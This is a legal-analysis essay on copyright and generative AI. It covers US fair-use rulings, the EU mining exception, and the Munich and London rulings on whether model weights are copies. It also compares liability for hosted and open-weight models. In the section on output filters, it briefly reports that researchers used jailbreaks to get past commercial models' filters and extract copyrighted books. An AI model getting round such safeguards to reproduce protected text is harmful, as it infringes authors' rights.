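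The opinion contains little about generative AI. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's tool "was not a generative AI" because it created no new expression. This leaves open whether a system that creates new expression would have a stronger defense. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's reasoning threatens AI developers. Authors Alliance (2026) objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Merger would also matter for a medical handbook, because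 there are few ways to state a dose.

*Ross* may be more relevant than the chatbot cases to a clinic that fine-tunes a model on its handbook. A model that answers doctors' dosing questions serves much the same purpose as the handbook, and convenience would be a weak excuse for copying it. But the clinic has bought the handbook and is not selling a rival. The publisher would also have to address cases like *ASTM v. UpCodes*. In that case, the same appeals court found in April 2026 that a website was probably entitled to republish technical standards that had become part of building codes. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* explains that the standards organization had failed to prove that the website was taking over its market.

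The next major ruling will probably come in *In re OpenAI*, which combines about a dozen suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those by the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide fair use without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. He had not ruled as of November 11 (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

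### Whether competition counts as market harm

The fourth fair-use factor is the effect on the market for the original work. If a chatbot gives users a novel's text, they may not buy the novel, and everyone agrees that this counts as harm. The dispute is about market dilution, the theory that new works can cause such harm by competing with the novel even if they copy none of its text. Chhabria suggested in *Kadrey* that a model trained on novels could help people produce so many new ones, so cheaply, that sales of the originals fall.

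The market dilution theory draws support from the fourth fair use factor, which concerns the work's market and value and is not limited to losses from copies. A developer that copies novels to build a machine for writing novels may also reduce the incentive to write them, which copyright exists to protect. Judge Alsup had compared AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write, which authors cannot object to even if the children later write competing books. Judge Chhabria thought the comparison failed because one person with a model can produce far more than any pupil. He expected newer writers of genre fiction to be more exposed to the harm than famous ones. The US Copyright Office also endorsed the theory in May 2025, though it called the area "uncharted territory" and its views do not bind courts.

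The main argument against market dilution is that copyright gives authors control over their expression, not over their competitors. If a new spy novel copies nothing protected from an older one, the older author has no claim, however many readers switch. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) makes this argument and points out that Chhabria's discussion of dilution was not necessary to his decision, since Meta won. The harm is also hard to attribute to a particular act of copying, because a model trained without one author's books could produce nearly as many competing novels.

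The US Justice Department took the same side in *In re OpenAI* on September 1. *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the department calling market dilution "deeply flawed". The department argued that courts should assess a model's outputs separately from the copying done in training, and that works in the same genre do not cause the relevant kind of harm unless they are substantially similar. Stein does not have to follow the government's view, but he is bound by the federal appeals court in New York, whose 2025 opinion in *Romanova v. Amilus* emphasized uses that make the original's protected expression available to the public. That emphasis favors OpenAI, unless the publishers can show that its products reproduce their articles.

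*Ross*, decided four weeks after the government's filing, complicates this argument. Ross's tool returned only public court opinions, so its outputs contained none of Thomson Reuters' protected text, yet the court found market harm because the product was a substitute for Westlaw. The court also assessed the training in light of the product's purpose. But Ross had copied from the company it wanted to replace, a much closer connection than the one between a novel and a general chatbot. The ruling therefore helps the publisher of a specialized reference work whose rival trained on that work more than it helps a novelist. It does not bind courts in New York or California.

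The parties also disagree about lost license fees. Chhabria held that authors have no right to monopolize the market for training licenses, but the trial judge in *Ross* counted harm to a potential market for legal training data. News publishers now sell some licenses, but Sag argues that these deals cover a tiny fraction of the text a leading model needs and that licensing cannot scale to billions of works. The Justice Department added that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees. If so, a licensing requirement would be hardest on small developers, including those that publish their weights.

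### The European exception

In the EU, the first question is whether training fits the text-and-data-mining exception. Training computes patterns from text, which fits the exception's wording, but critics argue that lawmakers in 2019 had research tools in mind, not products that generate text. The EU's AI Act of 2024 weakens that objection. It requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs under this exception, which would make little sense if the exception never applied to training.

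Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave his opinion on November 3, 2026, in *Like Company v. Google*, the first generative AI case before the EU's highest court. An advocate general proposes a solution to the judges but does not decide the case. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considered the questions about training inadmissible because there was no evidence that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He answered them anyway for completeness, and concluded that the exception generally permits training on protected works.

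Szpunar's view could be influential, since KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) notes that the court often follows its advocates general. But if the judges also agree with him that the questions are inadmissible, they may not address training at all. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also warns that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are provisional.

According to KIberblick, Szpunar thinks the lawful access requirement rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. Meta's copies, which Chhabria excused, would therefore probably fall outside the exception. A permanent library like Anthropic's would also conflict with the exception's limit on how long developers may keep copies.

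In EU law, economic harm is assessed under the three-step test. An exception may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably prejudice the work's owner. Szpunar examined all three conditions and found no reason in them to read the exception more narrowly. The opt-out is therefore the main protection for an author who fears competition from AI.

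An opt-out must be express. Website owners commonly make it machine-readable with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should not collect. Developers that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to following robots.txt. It is less certain whether an opt-out written in ordinary language is valid. In a photographer's suit against LAION, a German group that compiles training datasets, a Hamburg court suggested in September 2024 that ordinary language in a website's terms could be enough. In December 2025 the appeals court disagreed, at least for copying done in 2021, because the photographer had not shown that software at the time could interpret such terms. The appeals court allowed a further appeal.

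A robots.txt file covers only the website that hosts it, so a handbook publisher can use one to block crawlers from its own site but not from a hospital's site that carries the same chapters. For works that are not publicly online, such as a handbook sold to clinics, the directive also allows the owner to opt out by contract or by notice. A European clinic that wants to fine-tune a model should therefore read the handbook's purchase terms and copyright page. A publisher cannot remove its text from an existing model by opting out later.

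Developers could try to avoid these rules by training outside the EU. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts the US government's position with Recital 106 of the AI Act, which says that developers offering general-purpose models in the EU should respect EU copyright rules wherever they trained the models. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding. In Europe too, some scholars worry about who could afford to comply with stricter rules. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe toward a licensing economy in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service.

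### What training law leaves open about the finished model

A ruling that training was fair use covers the copies a developer made in order to train, but not necessarily a copy that remains in the weights. Neither Alsup nor Chhabria faced a model shown to reproduce the plaintiffs' books, so neither decided what would follow if Llama contained most of a novel and anyone could download it. In November 2025, a Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics memorized in a model's weights were copies that the mining exception did not cover.

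Courts have also not settled what happens to a model if its training was unlawful. Ross had shut down its service in 2021, so the appeals court had no working product to consider. Anthropic paid compensation for the pirated library and continued to offer Claude. US courts can order infringing copies destroyed, but whether they could order this for a model depends largely on whether its weights are a copy of the works. The same question matters to a clinic that downloads an open-weight model, because if the weights contain a copy of someone's book, the clinic makes another copy when it saves the file.

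## Whether trained weights are themselves a copy

If a model's weights contain a copy of a handbook chapter, a company can infringe the publisher's copyright just by copying the weights to another server, before anyone asks the model a question. Filtering the chapter out of the model's answers would not prevent this. The publisher would also have a simpler case, since it would only have to show that the chapter can be recovered from the weights. If it sued over outputs instead, it would have to show which passages the model generated, and the developer could blame the user who asked for them.

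If the weights are not a copy, the publisher can still sue over the copies the developer made for training and over any outputs that repeat its text. But a developer that trained lawfully, or in a country where the publisher cannot easily sue, could then distribute the finished model freely.

European courts have given three judgments on the question since November 2025, and the results conflict.

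| Case | Court and date | Works and model | Did the court find a copy in the weights? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* | Regional court, Munich, November 11, 2025 | Lyrics of nine songs; models behind ChatGPT | Yes | Under appeal |
| *GEMA v. Suno* | Same court, July 31, 2026 | Six pieces of music; a music generator | Yes | Not final |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* | High Court, London, November 4, 2025 | Photographs; an image generator | No | Appeal apparently still pending |

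### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, a German collecting society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had produced in response to simple requests. The court thought the lyrics were too long and complex to have come out by chance. The requests did not contain them, so they had to come from the weights.

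The Munich court held that memorization in the weights is reproduction under the EU's 2001 copyright directive. Okoń adds in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that the court treated the outputs as separate infringements. The court considered it sufficient that a computer can turn the weights back into lyrics, even though nobody can read the lyrics in the weights themselves. Wyczik's critical post about the judgment, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, says the possibility of reconstructing a work was enough for the court even if the model held no physical copy.

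OpenAI relied on the text-and-data-mining exception. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while assembling a training corpus, but not lyrics that remain in the finished model. Mining extracts information about works, such as how often two words occur together. In the court's view, preserving the lyrics themselves goes beyond this and interferes with the authors' ability to earn money from them. A developer could therefore comply with the exception throughout training and still produce an infringing model.

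### Music in Suno's generator

The same court went further in July 2026. Suno is a US company whose software generates songs from typed descriptions, and GEMA sued it over six pieces of music, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Munich Regional Court I (2026) recorded that Suno trained its model in the United States on millions of complete recordings, and that it had taken the disputed songs from YouTube by circumventing a technical barrier to downloading.

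To test the generator, GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in a song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s", but specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. Because the lyrics were in the prompt, their appearance in the output doesn't show whether the weights contain them. But GEMA argued that a melody matching the original had to come from the model, because lyrics affect only which syllables are stressed.

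GEMA entered the same prompt 4 times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit. Each prompt yields two recordings, so GEMA had up to 352 versions of "Atemlos" and submitted the one that documented the infringement most clearly. It said that other versions infringed too, so the number of prompts does not show how rare a close match was.

Music also raised a difficulty that lyrics had not, because Suno's software discarded detail by design before training. It cut each recording into pieces about 10 to 50 milliseconds long and turned each piece into a token that encodes properties such as volume and timbre. A three-minute song becomes between 3,600 and 18,000 tokens. Even a model that had retained every token therefore could not return the exact recording.

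The court answered that an exact copy is not necessary. According to Conventus Law, it held that a model memorizes a work when its parameters take over at least part of the content itself, beyond the patterns and correlations that a model normally extracts. The test depends on which parts of the work the model has taken, not how much. This is a looser standard than in the OpenAI case, where the court had described the lyrics as taken over "completely". It suits music, because listeners recognize a tune in a different arrangement. It would be harder to apply to a medical handbook, because much of the content is facts that copyright does not protect, and a court would first have to separate the facts from the wording.

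Suno also argued that its model lacked the capacity to store its training data. The court replied that GEMA had never claimed the model stored everything, only these six works, and that research links memorization to how often a work appears in the training set. This is consistent with the capacity measurements of Morris and colleagues.

The court ordered Suno to stop reproducing the six works in model parameters stored in Germany or face a fine of up to €250,000 per breach. It also held Suno liable for damages over four of them. GEMA can already enforce the storage ban if it provides €150,000 as security. German law applied to the weights because an outside provider kept the model on servers in Germany, close to users there. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), an article from the London freelance branch of a journalists' union, reports that the court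 also ruled against Suno on the US training copies, after 30 pages on fair use.

### Objections to the Munich reasoning

Critics dispute that a set of weights can be a copy. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* describes a saved model as a huge matrix of numbers, a statistical representation that nobody can open to read a song or a news article. On this view, the developer made ordinary copies when it collected and cleaned the texts, but it can delete those after training, and the weights that remain are not copies of that kind.

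People cannot read a model's weights directly, but they cannot read an MP3 file either. In the Suno case, the court compared the model with MP3 and JPEG files, which also discard detail and need software to turn them back into sound or pictures. The comparison is imperfect because an MP3 player returns the same song every time, whereas a model needs a suitable prompt and often some chance. That chance does not come from the weights. Munich Regional Court I noted that the neural network always computes the same probabilities from the same input, and that randomness enters afterwards, when other software picks the next token.

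An MP3 file holds only one song, while a memorized song shares its weights with everything else the model has learned. Wyczik points out that no single parameter corresponds to a protected work, and that memorization depends on many parts of the model interacting. This makes a memorized work hard to locate, but it is a weaker argument that the work is absent. A file scattered in pieces across a disk is still a copy if the computer can put the pieces back together.

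Wyczik has a stronger point about the evidence. The court in the OpenAI case appears to have inferred copies partly from short fragments, such as a 25-word chorus, which is shorter than researchers generally require. A model is unlikely to reproduce a distinctive 25-word chorus by coincidence, but the court had no comparison with lyrics the model could not have seen. Cooper and colleagues use this kind of comparison to rule out ordinary prediction. Judges who follow the Munich approach in a case about reference works would need such a comparison, because one handbook's dosing instructions often look much like another's.

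Another objection is that the output may reflect the prompt more than the model, since a user who types in half a page to get the other half has supplied much of the information and chosen to make the copy. This objection has some force against tests with long prompts. It has less force in the OpenAI case, where the users supplied little more than a song title, and in the Suno case, where GEMA left the elements it was testing for out of its prompts.

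The most serious objection, which Wyczik raises, is that treating incidental memorization as infringement undermines the purpose of the mining exceptions. Lawmakers allowed developers to copy works for analysis, but training a large model on web text almost always leaves some passages in the weights. If each of those passages is an unlawful copy, the law permits the training but forbids the use of the resulting model. The blog IPKat suggests a possible reply in a post on a different case before the EU's highest court. It notes an advocate general's remark that incidental copies are still copies, and considers the remark a useful pointer for the debate about memorization. The reproduction right has no general exemption for accidental copies.

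A developer also has some control over what its model memorizes, for example by removing duplicates or using Goldfish loss. These methods are imperfect, but they make it harder to argue that memorization is an unavoidable result of training. The Munich judgments give a claim to the owners of works that someone can recover from a model, so they do not make every model unlawful in every respect. For most of the models and books Cooper and colleagues tested, those owners would be few. But one such owner may be enough to stop a company from storing the whole model in Germany, since the memorized song and the rest of the model are in the same file.

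### The photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from written descriptions. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. That left a claim of secondary infringement, under UK law that forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy". An imported article counts as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

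Getty argued that Stability's model weights were an infringing copy because making them in the UK would have involved copying Getty's photographs. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* explains that Getty did not claim the model was, or contained, a copy of any of those photographs, but argued that the statute does not require one.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed that an "article" can be intangible, so a downloaded file can qualify. But she held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy, and that using copies to make something does not turn the result into one. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* quotes her as saying it was "not enough" that copies of the photographs existed when the model was made. On the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored Getty's works, according to Adde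 (2026) in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

The Suno ruling and the London judgment answered different questions and reached opposite outcomes, although The Freelance describes the first as directly contradicting the second. GEMA had presented lyrics and melodies that the models had produced, and the Munich court decided the legal consequences of a work being in the weights. Getty had accepted that its photographs were not in the weights, so the London court never had to decide that point.

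The difference in evidence therefore explains most of the split, and the difference in statutes matters less. The statutes did shape Getty's argument, because the company needed a claim about imports after dropping its claim about training. But the UK definition of copying includes storing a work in any medium by electronic means. An English judge who saw a model output most of a novel could rely on that definition to reach the same result as the Munich court without contradicting Smith.

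The medium alone explains little. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from an image step by step, and Suno's system includes one too. Images may be harder to test than text, because a court has to decide how similar two pictures must be, whereas software can count matching words. But the Munich court faced a similar problem with melodies and still found copies.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, as IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reported. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* said in 2026 that Getty would argue its case in the Court of Appeal that week. No judgment appears to have been issued yet. Taylor Wessing (2026) thinks the court could uphold the result for different reasons, especially if it consults the parliamentary debates on the 1988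 statute.

A win for Getty would leave open whether weights contain copies, but courts would not need to answer that question for imported models. Getty's reading of the statute is broader than the Munich rulings because it could cover a model that had retained nothing recoverable from the plaintiff's works. It is also narrower, since it depends on someone importing the weights. Taylor Wessing notes that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion enters the UK, while the web-based version runs on servers abroad.

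### The passage in Szpunar's opinion

The EU's highest court could settle the matter for Germany and the other member states, but it may not do so soon. In his November 2026 opinion in *Like Company v. Google*, Advocate General Szpunar discusses the copying in two parts. One covers training and the stages before it, and the other is headed "The trained model in itself". Both come under a larger heading according to which the use of protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. This is largely accepted for the files in a developer's dataset but disputed for the weights.

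The passage on the trained model has limited force because it belongs to the part of the opinion on training, where Szpunar considers the questions inadmissible. If the judges agree, they can decide the case on the chatbot's answers alone. Verfassungsblog wrote in July 2025 that the court would probably be able to leave aside the "tricky question" of whether a model is a copy, though it considered it reasonable to argue that a model may be one.

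The appeal in *GEMA v. OpenAI* concerns the weights directly, so it may be a better way to settle whether they are a copy. The German appeal judges can decide the question themselves or refer it to the EU court, and this time it would rest on evidence that the works were in the model.

### Derivative works and copies in US law

According to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (2026), more than a hundred pending suits claim that generative AI infringes copyright, but no US court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of works it has memorized.

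Some early plaintiffs argued more broadly that a model is a derivative work of everything its developer trained it on. A derivative work is a new work based on an older one, such as a translation or film version of a novel, and the copyright owner has the exclusive right to prepare one. Judges dismissed the claim that the model was a derivative work in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, brought by artists, and in *Kadrey v. Meta*. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a judge dismissed the claim that every output was a derivative work.

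These claims failed because a derivative work has to take protected expression from the original, and the plaintiffs relied only on the fact of training. In 2023 Judge Chhabria saw no way to understand Llama's weights as a recasting or adaptation of any plaintiff's book. Unlike a film of a novel, which contains the novel's characters and scenes, a model trained on a million novels may contain nothing recognizable from most of them. The theory would also have made every large model a derivative of billions of works, including many that left no recoverable trace. The argument in *Tremblay* had the same weakness, since an answer about the weather does not resemble a novel just because the novel was in the training data.

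A claim about specific memorized works avoids this problem. After their first defeat, the artists in *Andersen* rewrote their complaint to allege that Stable Diffusion contained compressed copies of their pictures. In August 2024 the judge found the allegation plausible enough for the case to continue, but did not decide whether it was true.

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. US law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which it "can be perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", if necessary with the help of a machine. A disk with the weights on it is a material object. If running the model produces a chapter of a handbook, someone can reproduce the chapter from the disk. The weights also last for years, so the copy is more than transitory.

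Cooper and Grimmelmann reject the comparison of a model to a video recorder, which can copy any film but contains none when it leaves the factory. They conclude that a model is a copy only of the works it has memorized. Llama 3.1 70B would be a copy of *Harry Potter* and *1984*, but not of the many books in its training data that nobody can extract from it.

### How easily the text has to come out

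Lemley and Cooper do not think courts will go this far. They predict that courts will take a functional approach and find that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is straightforward to extract that work in outputs. They find the statute and the case law "largely unhelpful", because courts have never had to decide whether something that may or may not produce a work is a copy of it. A DVD shows the same film every time, whereas a model might generate a paragraph once in three tries or once in a trillion.

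Lemley and Cooper offer this as a forecast, and they call the result unsatisfying as policy. Cooper's part in both articles is not a contradiction, since the other article interprets the statute and this one predicts how judges will apply it. Lemley has represented AI companies in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, as the article discloses, and had no clients as of July 2026.

The word "straightforward" is hard to apply. In two of the 50-token examples worked out earlier, a user who wants a 95% chance of seeing the passage needs seven tries if each correct token has a probability of 98%, and about 580 if each has a probability of 90%.

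The 98% passage would surely meet the test. Several doctors at the same clinic could get it in one morning if their prompts led up to it. The 90% passage is harder to classify. No doctor would enter the same prompt 580 times, but a short program could. With a 50-token prompt, the 580 tries would cost about $1.40 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.2. GEMA entered one prompt 176 times for a single song, and that many tries would have about a 60% chance of producing the 90% passage.

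The result also depends on a software setting outside the weights. These figures assume that the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, but it can also be set to always pick the most likely token. A correct token with a probability of 90% must be the most likely, since the others share the remaining 10%, so this setting reproduces both passages word for word on the first try. A court applying the functional test would have to decide whether to assume ordinary use or a determined user who adjusts the software.

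Under any reasonable interpretation, Llama 3.1 70B contains a large part of *Harry Potter* and almost none of *Sandman Slim*.

*The Da Vinci Code* is a closer case. The same model had memorized most of the book, but could reproduce only about an eighth of it word for word within 100,000 tries. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization accepts any method of reconstruction, so the publisher could use it to argue that most of the novel is in the weights. Under a functional test, the publisher would have to rely on the smaller figure, and the developer would reply that needing as many as 100,000 tries is far from straightforward.

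The software around a model could also matter. The provider of a hosted model can fix its sampling settings and block output that matches long passages from known books, while anyone who downloads the weights can change those settings and omit the filter. If courts consider what text a user can actually extract, the same weights might count as a copy on a user's own machine but not on a provider's server.

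## Liability and control with published weights and with hosted services

Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro both as a hosted service and as a download. Any liability Moonshot has for the copies it made in training is the same either way. But publishing the weights changes who makes the later copies, which country's law applies to them, and who can stop the model from producing a particular passage.

### If the weights contain a copy

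Suppose the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro contained a chapter of the clinic's handbook. A hosted provider that loads the weights onto many machines makes many copies of the chapter, but they all stay on servers it owns or rents. With published weights, each download creates a copy on someone else's machine, and the developer is passing copies to the public, which the distribution right covers. The clinic also makes a copy when it saves the weights, and in the United States it could be directly liable even if nobody at the clinic knew about the chapter.

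Lemley and Cooper conclude that developers of open-weight models may face higher damages than developers that keep their weights private. They think a strict application of the law leads to this result, but that the result "doesn't make much sense as a policy matter", because distributing a model openly does not in itself make it more problematic.

Statutory damages narrow the gap in the US, because a copyright owner who chooses them gets one award per work from each infringer, regardless of how many copies that infringer made. If the weights contained long passages from 100 registered books, the developer would face between $75,000 and $15 million, however many people downloaded the file. Many downloads could still push the award toward the top of that range, and every downloader is another possible defendant. Cooley notes that disputes over training have so far generally involved developers,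 not the companies that use their models.

The policy objection is persuasive for a copy that nobody ever reads. A chapter that nobody extracts from the weights costs the publisher no sales, wherever the weights are stored. It is weaker when someone wants the text, because a person with the weights can remove any filter and run the model as often as they like.

Even if the weights contain a copy, the developer may have a defense. Courts sometimes excuse copying as too trivial to matter, for example when a picture appears briefly in the background of a film. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court could treat a memorized work the same way if users cannot realistically extract it. They admit that this would extend the doctrine, and they cite a study which found that the triviality argument usually fails. This defense would help hosted providers more, since a developer that publishes its weights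 cannot rely on a filter that users can delete. Both can also argue fair use. If the copy only helps the model write new text, many of the arguments for treating training as fair use also apply to the copy.

In the case against Suno, Munich Regional Court I held that a model can contain a reproduction even if perceiving the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. Difficulty of access might mean that the work is not available to the public, but the reproduction right does not require public availability. On this reasoning, a provider such as Suno would still infringe by storing the model in Germany, even with a perfect filter.

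### If the weights contain no copy

If the weights contain no copy of the handbook, the clinic does not copy it by downloading the weights or backing them up. The developer remains liable for any unlawful copies it made for training. Under the functional test that Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to adopt, a passage that takes thousands of tries to extract probably does not legally count as being in the model. If the passage does come out, the output may still be an infringing copy, and whoever made it could be liable.

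A hosted model generates the passage on the provider's computers in response to a customer's prompt, while a clinic that downloads the weights generates it on its own computers. US courts generally hold a company directly liable only for "volitional conduct", meaning the company must have done more to cause the copy than own a system that others used. Copyhype (2026), a copyright law blog, traces this rule to an early case about an internet provider whose system automatically copied users' posts. In a later case about a cable company's remote recording service, an appeals court focused on "the person who actually presses the button".

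If courts apply that test to chatbots, the user counts as making the copy, even when it is made on the provider's servers. The comparison with recording television is strained, because someone who records a program has chosen it, while a doctor who asks about a dose has not chosen to receive a paragraph from a particular book. Copyhype argues that courts should drop the test and consider who designed and operated the system. That would make hosted providers easier to sue, but it would matter less for a developer that only published its weights, because the clinic would be operating the system.

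The Munich court reached a similar result on different grounds. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* reports that the court held the provider, Suno, liable rather than the user. Suno also claimed the protection that EU law gives to companies that host other people's content. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, the court refused because the prompts had not determined the music, so the songs were Suno's own content. A clinic that runs a downloaded model for its doctors would be closer to Suno's position than to that of Suno's users.

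### Secondary liability after *Cox v. Sony*

A developer that did not make an infringing output might still be secondarily liable for it. The US Supreme Court narrowed this kind of liability in March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were pirating music, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

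This helps developers that publish general-purpose models. Moonshot may know that some people will try to extract novels from its weights, but that knowledge alone would no longer make it contributorily liable for what they do. A company that advertised a model as a free replacement for a particular handbook, or fine-tuned one to recite it, would have a weaker defense.

The Supreme Court's ruling did not concern vicarious liability, which requires that a company profit from the infringement and have the power to stop it. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, a developer that gave them away earns little from any infringement and has little power to stop it. A hosted provider can block outputs and close accounts, so the dispute would be over whether it profits from the infringement. In *Cox*, the appeals court had rejected vicarious liability because subscribers paid the same fee whether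 or not they infringed. A provider that charges by the token earns a little from each infringing answer, but a plaintiff would have to show that this connects its profit closely enough to the infringement.

Copyhype quotes law professor Guy Rub, who wrote that plaintiffs might rely more on direct liability if contributory liability becomes harder to prove. Besides claims about training, the most promising direct claim against open-weight developers is that the weights themselves contain a copy, because it does not depend on what users do. Whether weights are copies therefore matters more for these developers than for hosted providers. In the United States, publishing weights is riskier than hosting a model if the weights are copies, but it may be safer if they are not, because the developer neither generates the outputs nor controls the people who do.

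A managed inference company that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro for customers did not train the model, but it stores the weights, generates the outputs and can filter them, so its exposure for what happens after training resembles that of any hosted provider. A website that stores weight files uploaded by others has a better claim to the protections for hosts. Copyhype notes that in the United States those protections cover both direct and secondary liability. The website would generally have to remove a file after a valid complaint.

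### Where the model is stored, offered and downloaded

Copyright is territorial, so one hosted model can fall under several countries' laws. Suno trained its model and hosts its website in the United States, but an outside company stored the model for Suno on servers in Germany. The Munich order covers four kinds of act. No court has applied these categories to downloadable weights, so the last column of the table gives only the nearest equivalent.

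| What Suno must not do with the six works | Place named in the order | Nearest equivalent for published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Copy them to train a music model | United States | The same copying by the developer |
| Store them as parameters in such a model | Germany | Saving the weights on a machine in Germany |
| Communicate them to the public by offering the model, or an application that uses it | Germany | Offering the weights to people in Germany |
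| Copy altered versions of them and communicate these to the public, as in the disputed outputs | None | Running the downloaded model and publishing the results |

The order also forbids Suno to have third parties make the copies, so it cannot avoid the storage ban by renting someone else's servers. In April 2026 Suno told the court that it no longer kept any weights in Germany. The court disregarded this statement because it came too late, and added that only a binding promise backed by a penalty would have removed the risk of repetition. Moving the servers out of Germany would solve only the storage problem, because the ban on offering the model applies as long as people in Germany can use it.

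GEMA lost one claim, under the making-available right. PPC Land explains that a user might need up to 176 identical prompts to get a song, so the court did not accept that people could access it when they chose. GEMA won under the broader right of communication to the public. A published weights file fits the making-available right better, since anyone can download it at any time. But the court considered access to the songs, not to the model, and a developer could argue that a downloaded model may also need many prompts to produce a song.

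When someone downloads a model's weights, their location matters as well. If a clinic in Munich saves the weights on its own machine, it makes a copy in Germany, even if the developer is in China and the file came from a server in the United States. In the United Kingdom, Getty's appeal may decide whether importing weights can infringe copyright even if they contain no copy of the training works. A developer can block downloads from a country, but many licenses allow redistribution, so someone else can put the file on another website.

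The Munich court heard GEMA's claim about Suno's training in the United States and applied US law to it. According to PPC Land, the court distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because Suno's outputs recognizably reproduced the works. But according to Reed Smith, German courts can hear such claims about acts abroad only from collecting societies, and only if the claims are linked to a German case. A handbook publisher therefore could not use this route for training in the United States, though it could still sue over weights stored in Germany.

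### What a developer can change after release

A hosted provider can check text before the user sees it. A simple output filter compares each run of, say, 50 generated tokens with an index of protected texts and stops the answer if it finds a match. If a handbook's publisher complains, the provider can add the handbook to the index, which updates the filter for every customer at once. But a filter that requires exact matches misses lightly edited copies. If the model changes one word in every 25, no 50-token run will match, although a reader would recognize the passage immediately.

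Researchers have also got past the filters of four commercial hosted models and extracted copyrighted books, according to Lemley and Cooper. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the team needed jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced large amounts of text without them. All four models date from 2025, so the tests show that filters can fail but don't measure how well current filters work.

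Providers can also limit how much each account generates. Suno allowed free users 10 tracks a day, and each prompt produced two. At that rate, the 176 prompts that GEMA entered for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" would have taken 36 days. But a $10 subscription included 500 tracks a month, enough for all 352 tracks. Such a limit stops a casual user more easily than a determined one, though a provider can also detect and suspend an account that keeps sending the same prompt.

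Nobody can do this for a model that runs on the user's own machine. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for long quotations, but users can undo this with further training. According to Reed Smith's comparison of open and closed models, a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can also remove the filters that came with it, even unintentionally. Hosted services differ in degree, because some also let customers fine-tune models, which can bring out text a model had memorized earlier.

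Developers cannot recall published weights. If Moonshot took the file down and released a corrected version, everyone who had downloaded the old one could keep using it. A court can order the developer to destroy its own copies, but not those held by people outside the case. Developers therefore have a strong reason to test for memorized works before publishing. Testing 200 books took Cooper and colleagues more than a year of processor time, however, so developers cannot test everything.

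### Indemnities, license disclaimers and fine-tuning

Reed Smith says that many providers of hosted models offer an indemnity, which is a promise to cover customers who are sued for copyright infringement over the model's output. To be covered, customers typically have to use the provider's built-in filters. A clinic that switched off a filter because it blocked useful dosing tables might lose this protection.

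A publisher can still sue the clinic if the provider has indemnified it. The indemnity determines who pays, and it is worth only as much as the provider can afford. The clinic should check whether the contract caps the amount, and whether it covers a model the clinic has fine-tuned or text the clinic supplied itself. Coverage of supplied text matters most if the clinic uploads the handbook, because the publisher might then object to the upload rather than to anything the provider did.

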